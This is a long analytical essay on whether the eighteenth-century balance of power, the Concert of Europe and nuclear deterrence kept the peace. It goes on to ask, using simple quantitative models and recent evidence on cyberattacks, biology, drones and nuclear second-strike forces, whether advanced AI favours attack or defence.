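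The usual reply is that no leader has ever trusted a first strike to work. McGeorge Bundy, formerly Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that a real political leader would regard a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of his own cities as a catastrophic blunder. The eight surviving missiles in the example could do much more damage. An attacker would also have to destroy submarines, silos and mobile launchers almost simultaneously, with no chance to rehearse against the real enemy. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, White House officials studied a surprise attack on the Soviet Union's small long-range force, but Kennedy did not pursue it. In the Cuban crisis he had several times as many nuclear warheads as Khrushchev, and he still looked for a deal.

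This is a good answer to the claim that vulnerable forces lead directly to war. It also suggests that deterrence does not need full mutual assured destruction, since the Soviet second strike was weak in 1962 and the fear of a few surviving bombs seems to have been enough. But a government may fear a first strike that its rival would never dare to launch. It may then scatter its weapons, let junior officers use them without permission, or plan to launch on warning. Each precaution makes an accident like those of 1962 and 1983 more likely. The United States also spent heavily for decades on finding and targeting Soviet forces, which suggests its leaders thought the attempt could be worthwhile.

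### Nuclear deterrence in 2026

Much of the framework the superpowers built around deterrence has disappeared. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Most countries have promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, but the treaty's 2026 review conference failed, as the previous two had.

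The United States is also expanding its missile defences. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a national system, now called Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in space. The ABM Treaty would have prohibited both the national coverage and the space weapons. The system might stop a small attack or an accidental launch, but Russian and Chinese planners have to consider how it would perform against the forces they had left after an American first strike.

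China has more reason to worry than Russia because its arsenal was small for so long. The US Defense Department estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024, and it expects more than 1,000 by 2030. China has also built hundreds of new silos. A larger Chinese force would be harder to destroy in a first strike, which Schelling would have found partly reassuring. But American planners have to consider the possibility of fighting Russia and China at the same time.

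Three large arsenals are harder to balance than two. Two rivals can agree to have equal numbers, but three cannot each have as many weapons as the other two combined. If the arsenals have sizes *x*, *y* and *z*, this would require *x* ≥ *y* + *z*, *y* ≥ *x* + *z* and *z* ≥ *x* + *y*. Adding these gives *x* + *y* + *z* ≥ 2(*x* + *y* + *z*), which is possible only if all three are zero.

Retaliation does not require equal numbers, however. *The Standstill Conundrum* notes that Britain and France have long sized their forces to get through Moscow's missile defences, without trying to match Russia's arsenal. A third power can even discourage an attack, because a state that uses many of its missiles against one rival is left weaker against the other. Both points hold only if forces can survive a first strike. If survival comes to depend on having more missiles than an attacker can target, each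 of the three powers has reason to plan against the other two combined and keep building.

War on the Rocks' *Two Myths about Counterforce* warns that American nuclear expansion would lead to a futile three-way arms race. It recommends that the United States target conventional forces and war-supporting industry instead of nuclear forces. The United States would then give up the chance to destroy some enemy weapons before launch if deterrence failed, which is the main reason supporters give for counterforce.

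## How strong is the evidence that these orders kept the peace?

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have gone more than 75 years without a war against each other. The members of the Concert once went 39 years. Luck, or some cause other than the order in place at the time, could explain these periods of peace. Political scientists and statisticians have therefore tried to measure how often states balance, how often great powers fight, and whether the risk of war ever changed.

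### How often do states balance?

European states have balanced fairly often, but late. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) found that over the last five centuries, great powers often allied against the strongest land power in Europe. Their earlier paper on the years 1495 to 1999 found a strong tendency to do this only once the leader had about a third or more of the great powers' total military strength. In a system of five great powers, a leader with a third of the total is twice as strong as each of the others, if those four are equal. A coalition that waits this long may still win, but the leader has had time to do a lot of damage.

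At sea, by contrast, coalitions against the leading state became fewer and smaller as naval strength became more concentrated in it, and more states allied with it than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' land. If they are right, whether other states would unite against a leader in AI may depend on whether they see it as a likely conqueror or a useful supplier.

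Balancing looks much less reliable outside modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) found no general tendency towards balance in eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years, including ancient China, ancient India, the rise of Rome and East Asia before 1900. One power often came to dominate. Threatened states had trouble cooperating, as did those facing Napoleon. The outcome depended more on whether a conqueror could govern the land it took, and whether new powers kept entering the system from outside. Qin, for example, could govern its conquests because it had built an administration that drew taxes and soldiers from them.

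These case studies depend on the judgement of the scholars who wrote them. But they cover many failures missing from the European record, and they make it hard to believe that a balance of power forms by itself whenever several states want to survive.

### Great-power wars before and after 1815

The standard list of great-power wars comes from Levy's *War in the Modern Great Power System* (1983), which covers 1495 to 1975. Levy found 64 wars with great powers on both sides, including 26 up to the end of the sixteenth century, 17 in the seventeenth, 10 in the eighteenth and 5 in the nineteenth. One of those five was the Napoleonic Wars, so only four came between Waterloo and 1914: the Crimean War and the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870–71.

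If great-power wars had kept breaking out at random at the eighteenth-century rate, about one a decade, the chance of four or fewer in those 99 years would have been about 3 percent. So the drop was probably not luck. However, the number of these wars had already been falling by a third or more each century for two centuries before the Concert. Extending that trend from 1800 would have given a forecast of about six great-power wars in the next hundred years, close to what happened.

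Battle deaths are better evidence for the Concert. Levy also found that great-power wars became deadlier as they became rarer, except in the century after 1815. By his estimates, the three largest wars between the Peace of Utrecht and 1792 killed about 1.4 million soldiers, or 18,000 a year over the whole period. The four wars between 1815 and 1914 killed about 450,000, or fewer than 5,000 a year, even though Europe's population had roughly doubled. Relative to population, the earlier period was about eight times as deadly. Schroeder's estimate in *The Transformation of European Politics* (1994) is similar, at seven or eight to one.

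This comparison leaves out the wars in which each order ended. Levy puts battle deaths at about 2.5 million for the wars of 1792–1815 and 7.7 million for the First World War. Including them raises average battle deaths to about 39,000 a year for 1713–1815 and 79,000 a year for 1815–1918. Adjusted for population, the two orders were about equally deadly. Whether to include the final war depends on whether the order helped to cause it. If the Concert ended in 1856, it can't be blamed for the First World War or credited with the 43 years of peace before it.

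Equal strength doesn't seem to have kept the peace. The political scientist William Moul tested the idea on the European great powers between 1815 and 1939, and found that those not separated by geography tended to fight as they approached parity. He argues that this happens because nobody can measure power precisely. A small error matters little when one side is obviously stronger, but when the two are nearly equal, both may expect to win. This is Fearon's problem of private information, and it is a reason to be wary of hoping that AI powers will be safer because they are evenly matched.

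Counts of great-power wars also omit most of the people the great powers fought. As Müller points out, the Concert did nothing to restrain European conquest overseas. At the Berlin Conference of 1884, the powers avoided a clash over colonies by dividing them up.

### Is the peace since 1945 unusual?

The historian John Lewis Gaddis made the phrase "the long peace" famous in a 1986 article of that name. He thought nuclear weapons only partly explained the peace. He also pointed to the simplicity of a world with two leading powers, the distance between them, their slight economic dependence on each other, reconnaissance satellites, and the unwritten rules they had developed, such as respecting each other's spheres of influence.

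The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the peace would have held without the bomb. He reasoned that the leaders of 1945 had just lived through a catastrophe, and that the two strongest countries were fairly content with what they had won. Soviet doctrine also favoured supporting revolutions over invading major powers, and Soviet leaders knew how much American industry could produce in a long war. Mueller agreed that nuclear war would be worse than another world war, but thought either prospect was enough to deter leaders, just as almost anyone who values their life would avoid jumping from the fifth floor as well as the fiftieth.

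Jervis replied that a conventional war can look winnable in a way that a nuclear war cannot. The Second World War supports his view, because memories of the First did not stop Hitler, who expected to defeat his enemies one at a time. Mueller's argument is still a serious problem for the claim that the Cold War proves deterrence works, because there was no Cold War without nuclear weapons to compare it with.

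Gaddis and Mueller both assume that there was an unusual peace to explain. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset, in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), doubts that the evidence shows this yet. He used the Correlates of War dataset, which lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He defined large wars as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen of these began between 1823 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003.

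Clauset then asked how often such a lull would appear if the odds of a large war had never changed. He kept each war's starting year but gave the war a new size, drawn at random from the sizes of all 95. He repeated this many times, and 62 percent of the simulated histories contained a lull at least as long and as quiet as the real one.

The figure is so high partly because it includes quiet stretches anywhere in the 181 years, since people picked out the years after 1945 only because they were quiet. Such a lull is much less likely in a 64-year period chosen beforehand. If 24 large wars were scattered at random over 181 years, about 10 percent of such periods would contain five or fewer. That is fairly low, but statisticians usually want less than 5 percent to rule out chance.

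Long lulls are common because a few wars are far bigger than the rest. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, finds that the larger wars follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme events are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. By his estimates, a war that has killed 10,000 soldiers has about a 30 percent chance of eventually killing 100,000, and one that has killed 100,000 has the same chance of reaching a million. He puts the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War at about 43 percent per century. The post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant.

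A test that needs another century of data could easily miss a real improvement. Clauset accepts that the risk may have fallen, although he thinks a dramatic fall would have shown up. His data cover all wars between states, including the Iran-Iraq War, and don't show whether nuclear weapons prevented a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They end in 2003, so they leave out the war that Russia began in 2022 by invading Ukraine, which is large by his definition.

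Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, used a different method and did find changes. They put the wars in date order and used an algorithm to look for points at which the mix of war sizes changed, with a penalty for each extra break to avoid finding too many. They were most confident in breaks that appeared under two ways of setting the penalty. The clearest breaks came around 1910 and 1950. This suggests that the first half of the twentieth century was unusually violent, but not necessarily that the second half was unusually peaceful. If the world wars were the exception, there is less need for nuclear deterrence to explain the relative peace that followed.

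*Pi-Change* (2026) finds two main breaks in the same kind of data, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because its algorithm treated breaks in 1914 and 1939 as likely from the start.

The answer also depends on whether to count deaths or deaths per head. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports that wars from 1816 to 2007 give little support for a long peace in the raw numbers, but clear support after adjusting for world population. The adjusted number is a fair measure of the danger to an average person. Clauset objects that it does little to explain why wars grow, because it implies that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier.

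The raw data are not very reliable either. Fagan and colleagues note that estimates of deaths in China's Taiping rebellion are commonly 20 million or more. The Correlates of War dataset records about 111,000 battle deaths and covers only the rebellion's second phase.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller examined how often states use force against each other separately from how far wars grow once they start. He measured the number of conflicts relative to the number of pairs of states that could plausibly fight. This rate was higher in the Cold War than in much of the nineteenth century, and fell sharply only after the Cold War ended. He found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate.

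If Braumoeller is right, the world was not especially peaceful in the years when mutual assured destruction mattered most. Deterrence may have prevented one enormous war while smaller ones continued, or the world may have avoided that war by luck.

People have mistaken a lull in war for a lasting decline before. In the 1850s, the English historian Henry Buckle wrote that wars were clearly becoming less frequent, since his country had been at peace for nearly forty years until the recent outbreak of hostilities. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of prediction methods, quotes him in its discussion of the long peace.

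### Three famous successes

The three orders are famous successes, so they can show how such an order works, but not how often such orders succeed. They also aren't independent cases, since the Concert had the same five great powers as the balance of power before it, and its founders had watched that balance fail.

Each of these orders also followed an enormous war, and exhaustion may have helped them get started, but it probably does not explain why two of them lasted so long. Müller himself says that the Concert was born of war weariness. But exhaustion seems to wear off in about twenty years. France and Austria were at war again in 1733, twenty years after the Peace of Utrecht, and the Second World War began twenty-one years after the First ended. The peace after 1815 lasted almost twice as long. American and Soviet leaders were still avoiding war in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was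 led by Mikhail Gorbachev, who had been a boy during the Second World War.

The evidence for nuclear deterrence also has a survivorship problem. Historians could study the failure of 1914 because most people lived through it, but a failed nuclear order might leave few people to study it. If the risk of nuclear war is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years is about 92 percent. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the chance is about 20 percent. Eighty years without a nuclear war would normally favour the lower risk by about 4.6 to 1, but that evidence may be weaker if few people would have survived to observe a war.

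Suppose a nuclear war would leave only a tenth as many people able to ask how safe the world has been. Among everyone who might ask, about 99 percent would have seen no nuclear war if the annual risk were 0.1 percent, compared with 71 percent if it were 2 percent. The absence of nuclear war would then favour the lower risk by only about 1.4 to 1. Philosophers disagree about whether to count observers this way. If this method is right, near failures such as the Cuban missile crisis are a better guide to the risk than the long peace, because people survive to record them.

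### The three orders compared

The three orders differed in who belonged to them, how members judged each other's strength and how much time they had to react.

| | Eighteenth-century balance | Concert of Europe | Nuclear deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | France, Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia, with weaker powers such as Spain | Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia, joined by France in 1818 | The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), with smaller nuclear powers |
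| What deterred attack | Shifting alliances and the cost of professional armies | The prospect that other powers would resist a change to the borders | Retaliation by forces that could survive a first strike |
| How rivals' strength was seen | Troops, land and revenue, with no agreed measure | Visible armies and land; conferences helped to reveal intentions | Satellites could count silos and launchers, but missed warheads in Cuba |
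| How fast power shifted | Slowly, until France introduced mass conscription in 1793 | Over decades, as Germany united and industrialised | Over years, as each side designed and built new weapons |
| Who was sacrificed | Poland and other weak states | Poles, liberal revolutionaries and colonised peoples | People caught in proxy wars; whole populations served as hostages |
| How it ended or nearly did | French conquests after 1792 | Joint consent failed around 1848–1856; general war came in 1914 | Near failures in 1962 and 1983; most arms treaties have since lapsed |

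## Does advanced AI favour attack or defence?

In 1914 European leaders hurried partly because many believed that attackers had the advantage. Nuclear rivals could be patient when enough of their missiles would survive an attack for them to retaliate. Both cases depended on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what the defender must spend to stop it. In a world with many AI powers, if AI tips this balance towards attack, those powers will have more to fear from one another even if none of them wants to dominate.

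### Jervis's four worlds

In his 1978 article on the security dilemma, Jervis asked whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. A fortress cannot move, so it threatens nobody, but a mobile army can repel an invasion or launch one. The possible answers give four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
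|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states have to arm like aggressors and may strike first. | The security dilemma exists but is mild, because arms protect their owner more than they threaten others. |
| States can tell them apart | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. States get some warning when a rival buys offensive arms. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming anyone. |

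Jervis thought that most periods of history came closest to the world in which offensive and defensive arms look alike but defence has the advantage. Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous world. Yet he argued that the technology of the time would have made Europe doubly stable if its leaders had understood it, so a state's beliefs about the offence-defence balance can matter as much as the balance itself.

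Much of AI looks the same whether it is meant for attack or defence. Software that finds flaws in programs is equally useful for repairing them and for exploiting them, and the biology behind vaccines overlaps with the biology behind weapons. There are exceptions, such as tools that only install repairs. But since rivals will often be unable to tell each other's intentions from the AI they build, a lot depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage.

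### Can anyone measure the balance before a war?

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has spent $1 million and the attacker needs to spend $3 million to get through, the ratio is 3 and defence has a large advantage. They treat the benefit of moving first separately, because a country that is cheap to defend when its army is ready can still be vulnerable to a surprise attack.

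Nobody knows how much an attacker needs until someone attacks. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) lists other common objections to the theory: most weapons can be used for both attack and defence, states misread the balance, and states change it to suit their plans. *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory* (Biddle, 2001) argues that strategy and tactics determine the balance more than technology does, and reports that its version of the theory performs better than the usual one. In 1940, the Allies had at least as many tanks as Germany, but the Germans massed theirs and broke through at one place. A count of tanks beforehand would not have predicted that France would fall in six weeks.

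In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber (2000) examined railways, improvements in artillery and small arms, the tank and nuclear weapons. He concluded that technology occasionally favours attack or defence, but that beliefs about which it favours have little effect on the likelihood of war. This contradicts Van Evera, who argued that a mistaken faith in attack did much to cause the First World War. If Lieber is right, AI that favours attack may not make war much more likely.

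It would still affect who wins, and therefore whether weaker states survive. Their survival is part of what supporters of a distributed AI world hope for. Four technologies are also a small sample. The objections most damage the idea of a single balance for a whole era, and Lynn-Jones himself recommends replacing it with several balances for different regions, pairs of states and kinds of theory. For AI, that means looking at each kind of conflict separately.

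### How the balance changes as both sides grow stronger

Even within one kind of conflict, the balance between attack and defence may change simply because both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, think this effect will matter more as AI spreads, because software is easy to copy and lets each side do far more of what it already does.

Suppose a computer system has ten undiscovered flaws. An attacker and the defender both search for them, and each finds any given flaw with probability *x*. The defender immediately repairs every flaw it finds, so an attack works only if the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender has missed. The chance of this is *x*(1 − *x*) for a single flaw and 1 − (1 − *x*(1 − *x*))^10 for at least one of the ten.

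Suppose a system has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender each have an independent probability *x* of finding any one of them. An attack works if the attacker finds a flaw that the defender has missed. If *x* is 0.01, an attack has about a 9 percent chance of working, because the attacker finds almost nothing. If *x* is 0.5, the chance is 94 percent. If *x* is 0.99, it falls back to 9 percent, because the defender has repaired nearly everything. Better tools for both sides therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. They measure it by the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about, which in this example rises from 0.1 to a peak of 2.5 and then falls back to 0.1.

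Their model of a ground invasion behaves in the same way. For example, a border might have ten crossings, each with room for one division. The attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. The two armies are always the same size.

- With one division each, the defender has a tenth of a division at every crossing. The attacker sends its whole division to one of them, loses a fifth of it, and gets 0.8 of a division through.
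- With three divisions each, the attacker fills three crossings and loses 0.6 of a division at each, so 1.2 divisions get through.
- With five divisions each, the defender has half a division everywhere. Any division that attacks is destroyed, and nothing gets through.

In both models, the attacker exploits gaps while the defender is stretched thin, until the defender has enough resources to cover every gap. A defender cannot always reach that point. Suppose it fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting. A quarter of the missiles get through, so 25 land in an attack of 100 and 250 in an attack of 1,000. The damage keeps growing unless the defender can fill the sky with interceptors, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it can, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They therefore expect growth in missile forces to favour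 attack at every scale.

### The assumption about repairs

The flaw example ends well for the defender mainly because it assumes that the defender repairs every flaw as soon as it finds it. If the defender repairs only half of the flaws it finds before the attacker can use them, the attack has a 99.9 percent chance of working at *x* = 0.99, instead of 9 percent, and better tools never start to help the defender. If it repairs nine out of ten in time, the chance is still 68 percent.

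The example also assumes that a system has a small, fixed number of flaws. With 1,000 flaws instead of ten, an attack at *x* = 0.99 is almost certain to work, and both sides would have to find 99.99 percent of the flaws to bring the chance of success back below 10 percent. Programmers also keep adding code, and some repairs introduce new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would clearly gain the advantage if they could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

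Other assumptions make the example too pessimistic about defence. It assumes the two sides search independently, but if both use similar AI tools they may tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Many attacks also need several flaws together. If an attack needs two, its chance of working is 76 percent at *x* = 0.5 but less than half a percent at *x* = 0.99. A defender with several layers of protection can therefore reach safety sooner than one with a single layer.

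The odds change again when states have unequal tools. If one state finds 90 percent of the flaws in any system and its rival finds 50 percent, the stronger state's attack is almost certain to work, but the weaker state's attack still has a 40 percent chance. In a world of many AI powers, a state that was behind in AI could still do harm in cyberspace.

### Cyberattacks: a growing danger for the badly defended

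AI systems have become much better at attacking computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on simulated networks that they have to break into step by step. One of these imitates a company's network and has 32 steps. The institute reported in March 2026 that, with the same computing budget, models completed almost ten steps on average in February 2026, up from fewer than two in August 2024. In April it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. In May it reported that a newer version had succeeded more often and had also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

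These ranges had no human defenders trying to stop the attack, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The results are therefore better evidence about badly defended networks than about well-defended ones. There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, notes that AI companies have found criminals and groups associated with governments using AI in real cyberattacks.

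Defenders have the same kind of tools. Google used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database program, and its developers fixed it before release. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, expect a few large technology companies to keep investing in such tools. But most organisations run old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install security updates. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

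Until now, many of these organisations have been safe because attacking them was not worth the effort. Skilled attackers are scarce, and vulnerable organisations have always outnumbered them. If an attack takes $10,000 of skilled labour and brings in $5,000, nobody carries it out. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same organisation becomes a target even though its defences have not changed.

AI may also shorten the time defenders have to react. According to research cited by Murphy and Stone, specialists took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working attack, so a business that installs updates within two weeks would often be in time. If AI does the same work in a day, even the third of British businesses that update that quickly will be late.

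For most organisations, AI probably favours attackers at the moment, because these organisations fix flaws too slowly for the assumption in the flaw example to hold. For the best-defended organisations the question is much more open, and AI may eventually favour them. This matters to governments as well as businesses, because hospitals, water companies and other services that a country needs in a crisis are often weakly defended.

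Conquest can be hard even when cyberattacks are easy. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it disabled a satellite network that the Ukrainian army used, but its troops still failed to take Kyiv. Defenders can also use cyberattacks against an invader's supplies and communications, so an advantage for attackers in cyberspace might sometimes help protect borders.

### Biological weapons: a weak defence and an uncertain contribution from AI

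A new disease would give an attacker a large advantage once it had spread. Drug companies developed COVID-19 vaccines faster than any before, but the first authorisations in Europe and the United States came about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. The difficulty of making biological weapons has so far helped protect people from deliberate epidemics. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the fear that AI will remove this obstacle, so that one determined person could do what used to take a team of experts.

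The best direct test so far gives that fear only limited support. A randomised trial published in February 2026 gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. About 5 percent of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the others, a difference chance could easily explain. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were consistent with anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

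The trial is therefore too small to show that AI gives novices no help. It also used models from mid-2025, and better ones have come out since. It provides little evidence about people who already have training, who may benefit more from an AI model's advice because they can act on it. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These precautions do not show that the models would have helped much.

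In biology, attack probably has the advantage mainly because of the nature of infectious disease, and it is unclear how much AI adds. A contagious weapon is a poor tool for a state that wants to dominate others, because the disease would spread back to its own people unless the state had secretly protected them. This is less of a restraint on a terrorist group or a very reckless government. If more people had access to such weapons, a world of many AI powers would be more dangerous even if every great power were cautious.

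### Drones and autonomous weapons: different answers at the front and behind it

Ground attackers need to concentrate their forces, as the example of the ten crossings shows, and drones have made this very dangerous. In Ukraine, both sides use small drones to watch the ground for miles around the front and to hit vehicles and groups of soldiers soon after they appear. Russia captured less than one percent of Ukraine's territory in each of 2024 and 2025, and enormous numbers of its soldiers died. In the example of the crossings, if drones made it too dangerous for the attacker to put more than half a division at any one crossing, the defender could seal the border with two and a half divisions instead of five.

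Drones slowed the front, but so did minefields, artillery and shortages of trained troops. It is also unclear whether drones will keep slowing advances. Either army can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Software that guides the drone over the last stretch makes jamming less useful, which helps attackers suppress defences as well as helping defenders stop advances.

Far from the front, cheap drones have helped attackers more. A long-range drone of the type Russia fires at Ukrainian cities may cost some tens of thousands of dollars, while an interceptor for the American Patriot air-defence system costs around $4 million, roughly a hundred times as much. Ukraine has since begun to use interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each, which can make defence cheaper than attack when they hit. Within a few years, the same war has thus favoured both attack and defence, as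 Biddle's emphasis on choices over technology would suggest. Surprise also still helps attackers. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred small drones into Russia by truck and damaged long-range bombers at their bases.

If drone swarms grow much larger, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the growth to help attackers at first, because a target has only so much ammunition and attention. Defenders might later catch up by filling the air around a ship or a base with their own drones, which, unlike missiles, can hover, coordinate with one another and attack several targets in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain. No army has fought with swarms on that scale, so the evidence either way is weak.

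### Why an uncertain balance is itself unsettling

There is no sound way to combine these findings into one verdict. An army can be almost unable to advance while its country's power stations are easy to disable, and we have no common unit for judging which matters more. Governments still have to act on some estimate. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, observes that the idea of an offense-defense balance appears throughout current policy debates, including those about a crisis in East Asia and who would gain by using cyber weapons first.

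Uncertainty is more dangerous when rivals disagree about who would win, as in Fearon's account. Rivals who shared the same uncertainty could still find a settlement that both preferred to war. But if one state trusts its new AI weapons and the other trusts its new AI defences, each may demand more than the other will concede. Such disagreements are more likely when nobody has used the weapons against a capable enemy.

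A cautious government that cannot tell whether AI favours attack will probably build offensive systems in case it does, and the security dilemma will push its rival to do the same. The two states can then behave as if they were in Jervis's doubly dangerous world even if defence has the advantage.

A small advantage for attack is not obviously safer than a large one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage, because small forces are then enough to deter attack. They do worst when attack has a middling advantage, because they need large forces to keep the peace and any war that breaks out is large. When attack has a very strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less costly. Even a short war, however, can end a weak state's independence.

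If Garfinkel and Dafoe are right that better tools help attackers first and defenders later, a state may also have a reason to attack early. For example, it might have a 94 percent chance of breaking into its rival's systems this year but expect that chance to fall to 9 percent once both sides have better tools. Its rival would know this and would have little reason to believe a promise to wait.

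## Could a power that falls behind in AI still strike back?

A state that expects its rival to break into its networks may still be fairly safe if it can retaliate afterwards. Even a weak Soviet nuclear force seems to have restrained Kennedy in 1962. In a world of many AI powers, some will usually be behind, so the order can last only if states can survive falling behind. A lagging state might rely on nuclear weapons. If it has none, or no longer trusts them, its AI would have to survive an attack and do serious harm in return.

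### The claim that a lead in AI would beat nuclear weapons

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a modest technological lead can decide a war. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones in about 100 hours of ground fighting. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) could be just as decisive. Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying the lead would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents", partly because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

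Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War is poor evidence for that last step. Aschenbrenner also cites the defence of Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 percent of about 300 Iranian drones and missiles. At that rate, if each had carried a nuclear warhead, about three warheads would still have got through.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks that cost, more than physics, has prevented attackers from disarming nuclear powers. An attacker would have to hit all of a country's nuclear forces before they can launch on warning, then intercept whatever survives. He suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the engineering and cut the cost of military hardware tenfold. Missile defence is uneconomic if an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile $1 million, but it becomes attractive if the interceptor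 costs $100,000.

But a tenfold cut would bring the $10 million interceptor down only to $1 million, the same as the missile. Pimpale's example needs a hundredfold cut, and even tenfold looks ambitious by his own figures. At two space-launch companies, research, development and administration make up between half and two-thirds of spending. If AI eliminated only these costs, total costs would fall two- or threefold. A tenfold cut would also require eliminating between two-thirds and four-fifths of production costs. Pimpale replies that engineering also accounts for much of the price of components. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its parts cost a few thousand. Large savings are therefore plausible, but his conclusion depends on savings in almost every kind of cost.

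### How many missiles would survive?

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a lagging state has 200 missiles, each on its own launcher, and the leader aims two warheads at every launcher. If each warhead destroys its target with probability *k*, the expected number of surviving missiles is 200 × (1 − *k*)², or eight when *k* is 0.8. If AI improves guidance and targeting until *k* is 0.95, the expected number falls to 0.5.

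Even when an average of only 0.5 missiles survive, there is about a 39 percent chance that at least one does, if the warheads succeed or fail independently. More importantly, the formula assumes that the leader knows where every launcher is. Extra warheads do not help against a launcher or submarine it has not found. The table adds two undetected submarines with 12 missiles each, and then ten launchers that the leader has not located.

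| Expected surviving missiles | *k* = 0.8 | *k* = 0.95 | *k* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader locates all 200 launchers; no submarines | 8 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Two undetected submarines as well | 32 | 24.5 | 24.0 |
| Two undetected submarines and ten unlocated launchers | 41.6 | 34.5 | 34.0 |

Once weapons are highly accurate, the success of a first strike depends almost entirely on detection. Suppose the lagging state has four submarines at sea and the leader has a 90 percent chance of finding and sinking each. The leader has only a 66 percent chance of sinking all four. To be 99 percent sure of sinking them all, it would need a 99.75 percent chance against each one.

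Missile defence could intercept some of the surviving missiles. A system that stops nine missiles in ten would have a 57 percent chance of letting at least one through if eight survive, and a 92 percent chance if 24 do. Stopping 99 in 100 would reduce the chance with 24 missiles to 21 percent. How acceptable these odds are depends on what a leader would risk for victory.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

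Radar does not penetrate far into seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and modern missile submarines are so quiet that nuclear submarines have collided under water. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI might change this. Software could combine faint signals from thousands of sonar, magnetic and satellite sensors, and underwater drones could follow any submarine it found. Pimpale would add hundreds of satellites, some with radar to spot the wakes of moving submarines and others with lasers that can reach about 200 metres down in clear weather.

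Better software does not remove the limits on these methods. A submarine can dive below 200 metres, stay under cloud or move slowly to leave less of a wake. Gravity sensors would have to become 10,000 to 100,000 times more sensitive to find one at 1,000 metres, according to Hackaday's *Hunting Submarines Via Gravity Is A Tough Errand* (2026). An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that a navy can also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers or send out drones that imitate them. Stefanick (2025) expects protection to improve faster than the threats, keeping missile submarines reliable for at least 20 years. This forecast can only cover technologies that people already foresee, and navies keep their best results secret.

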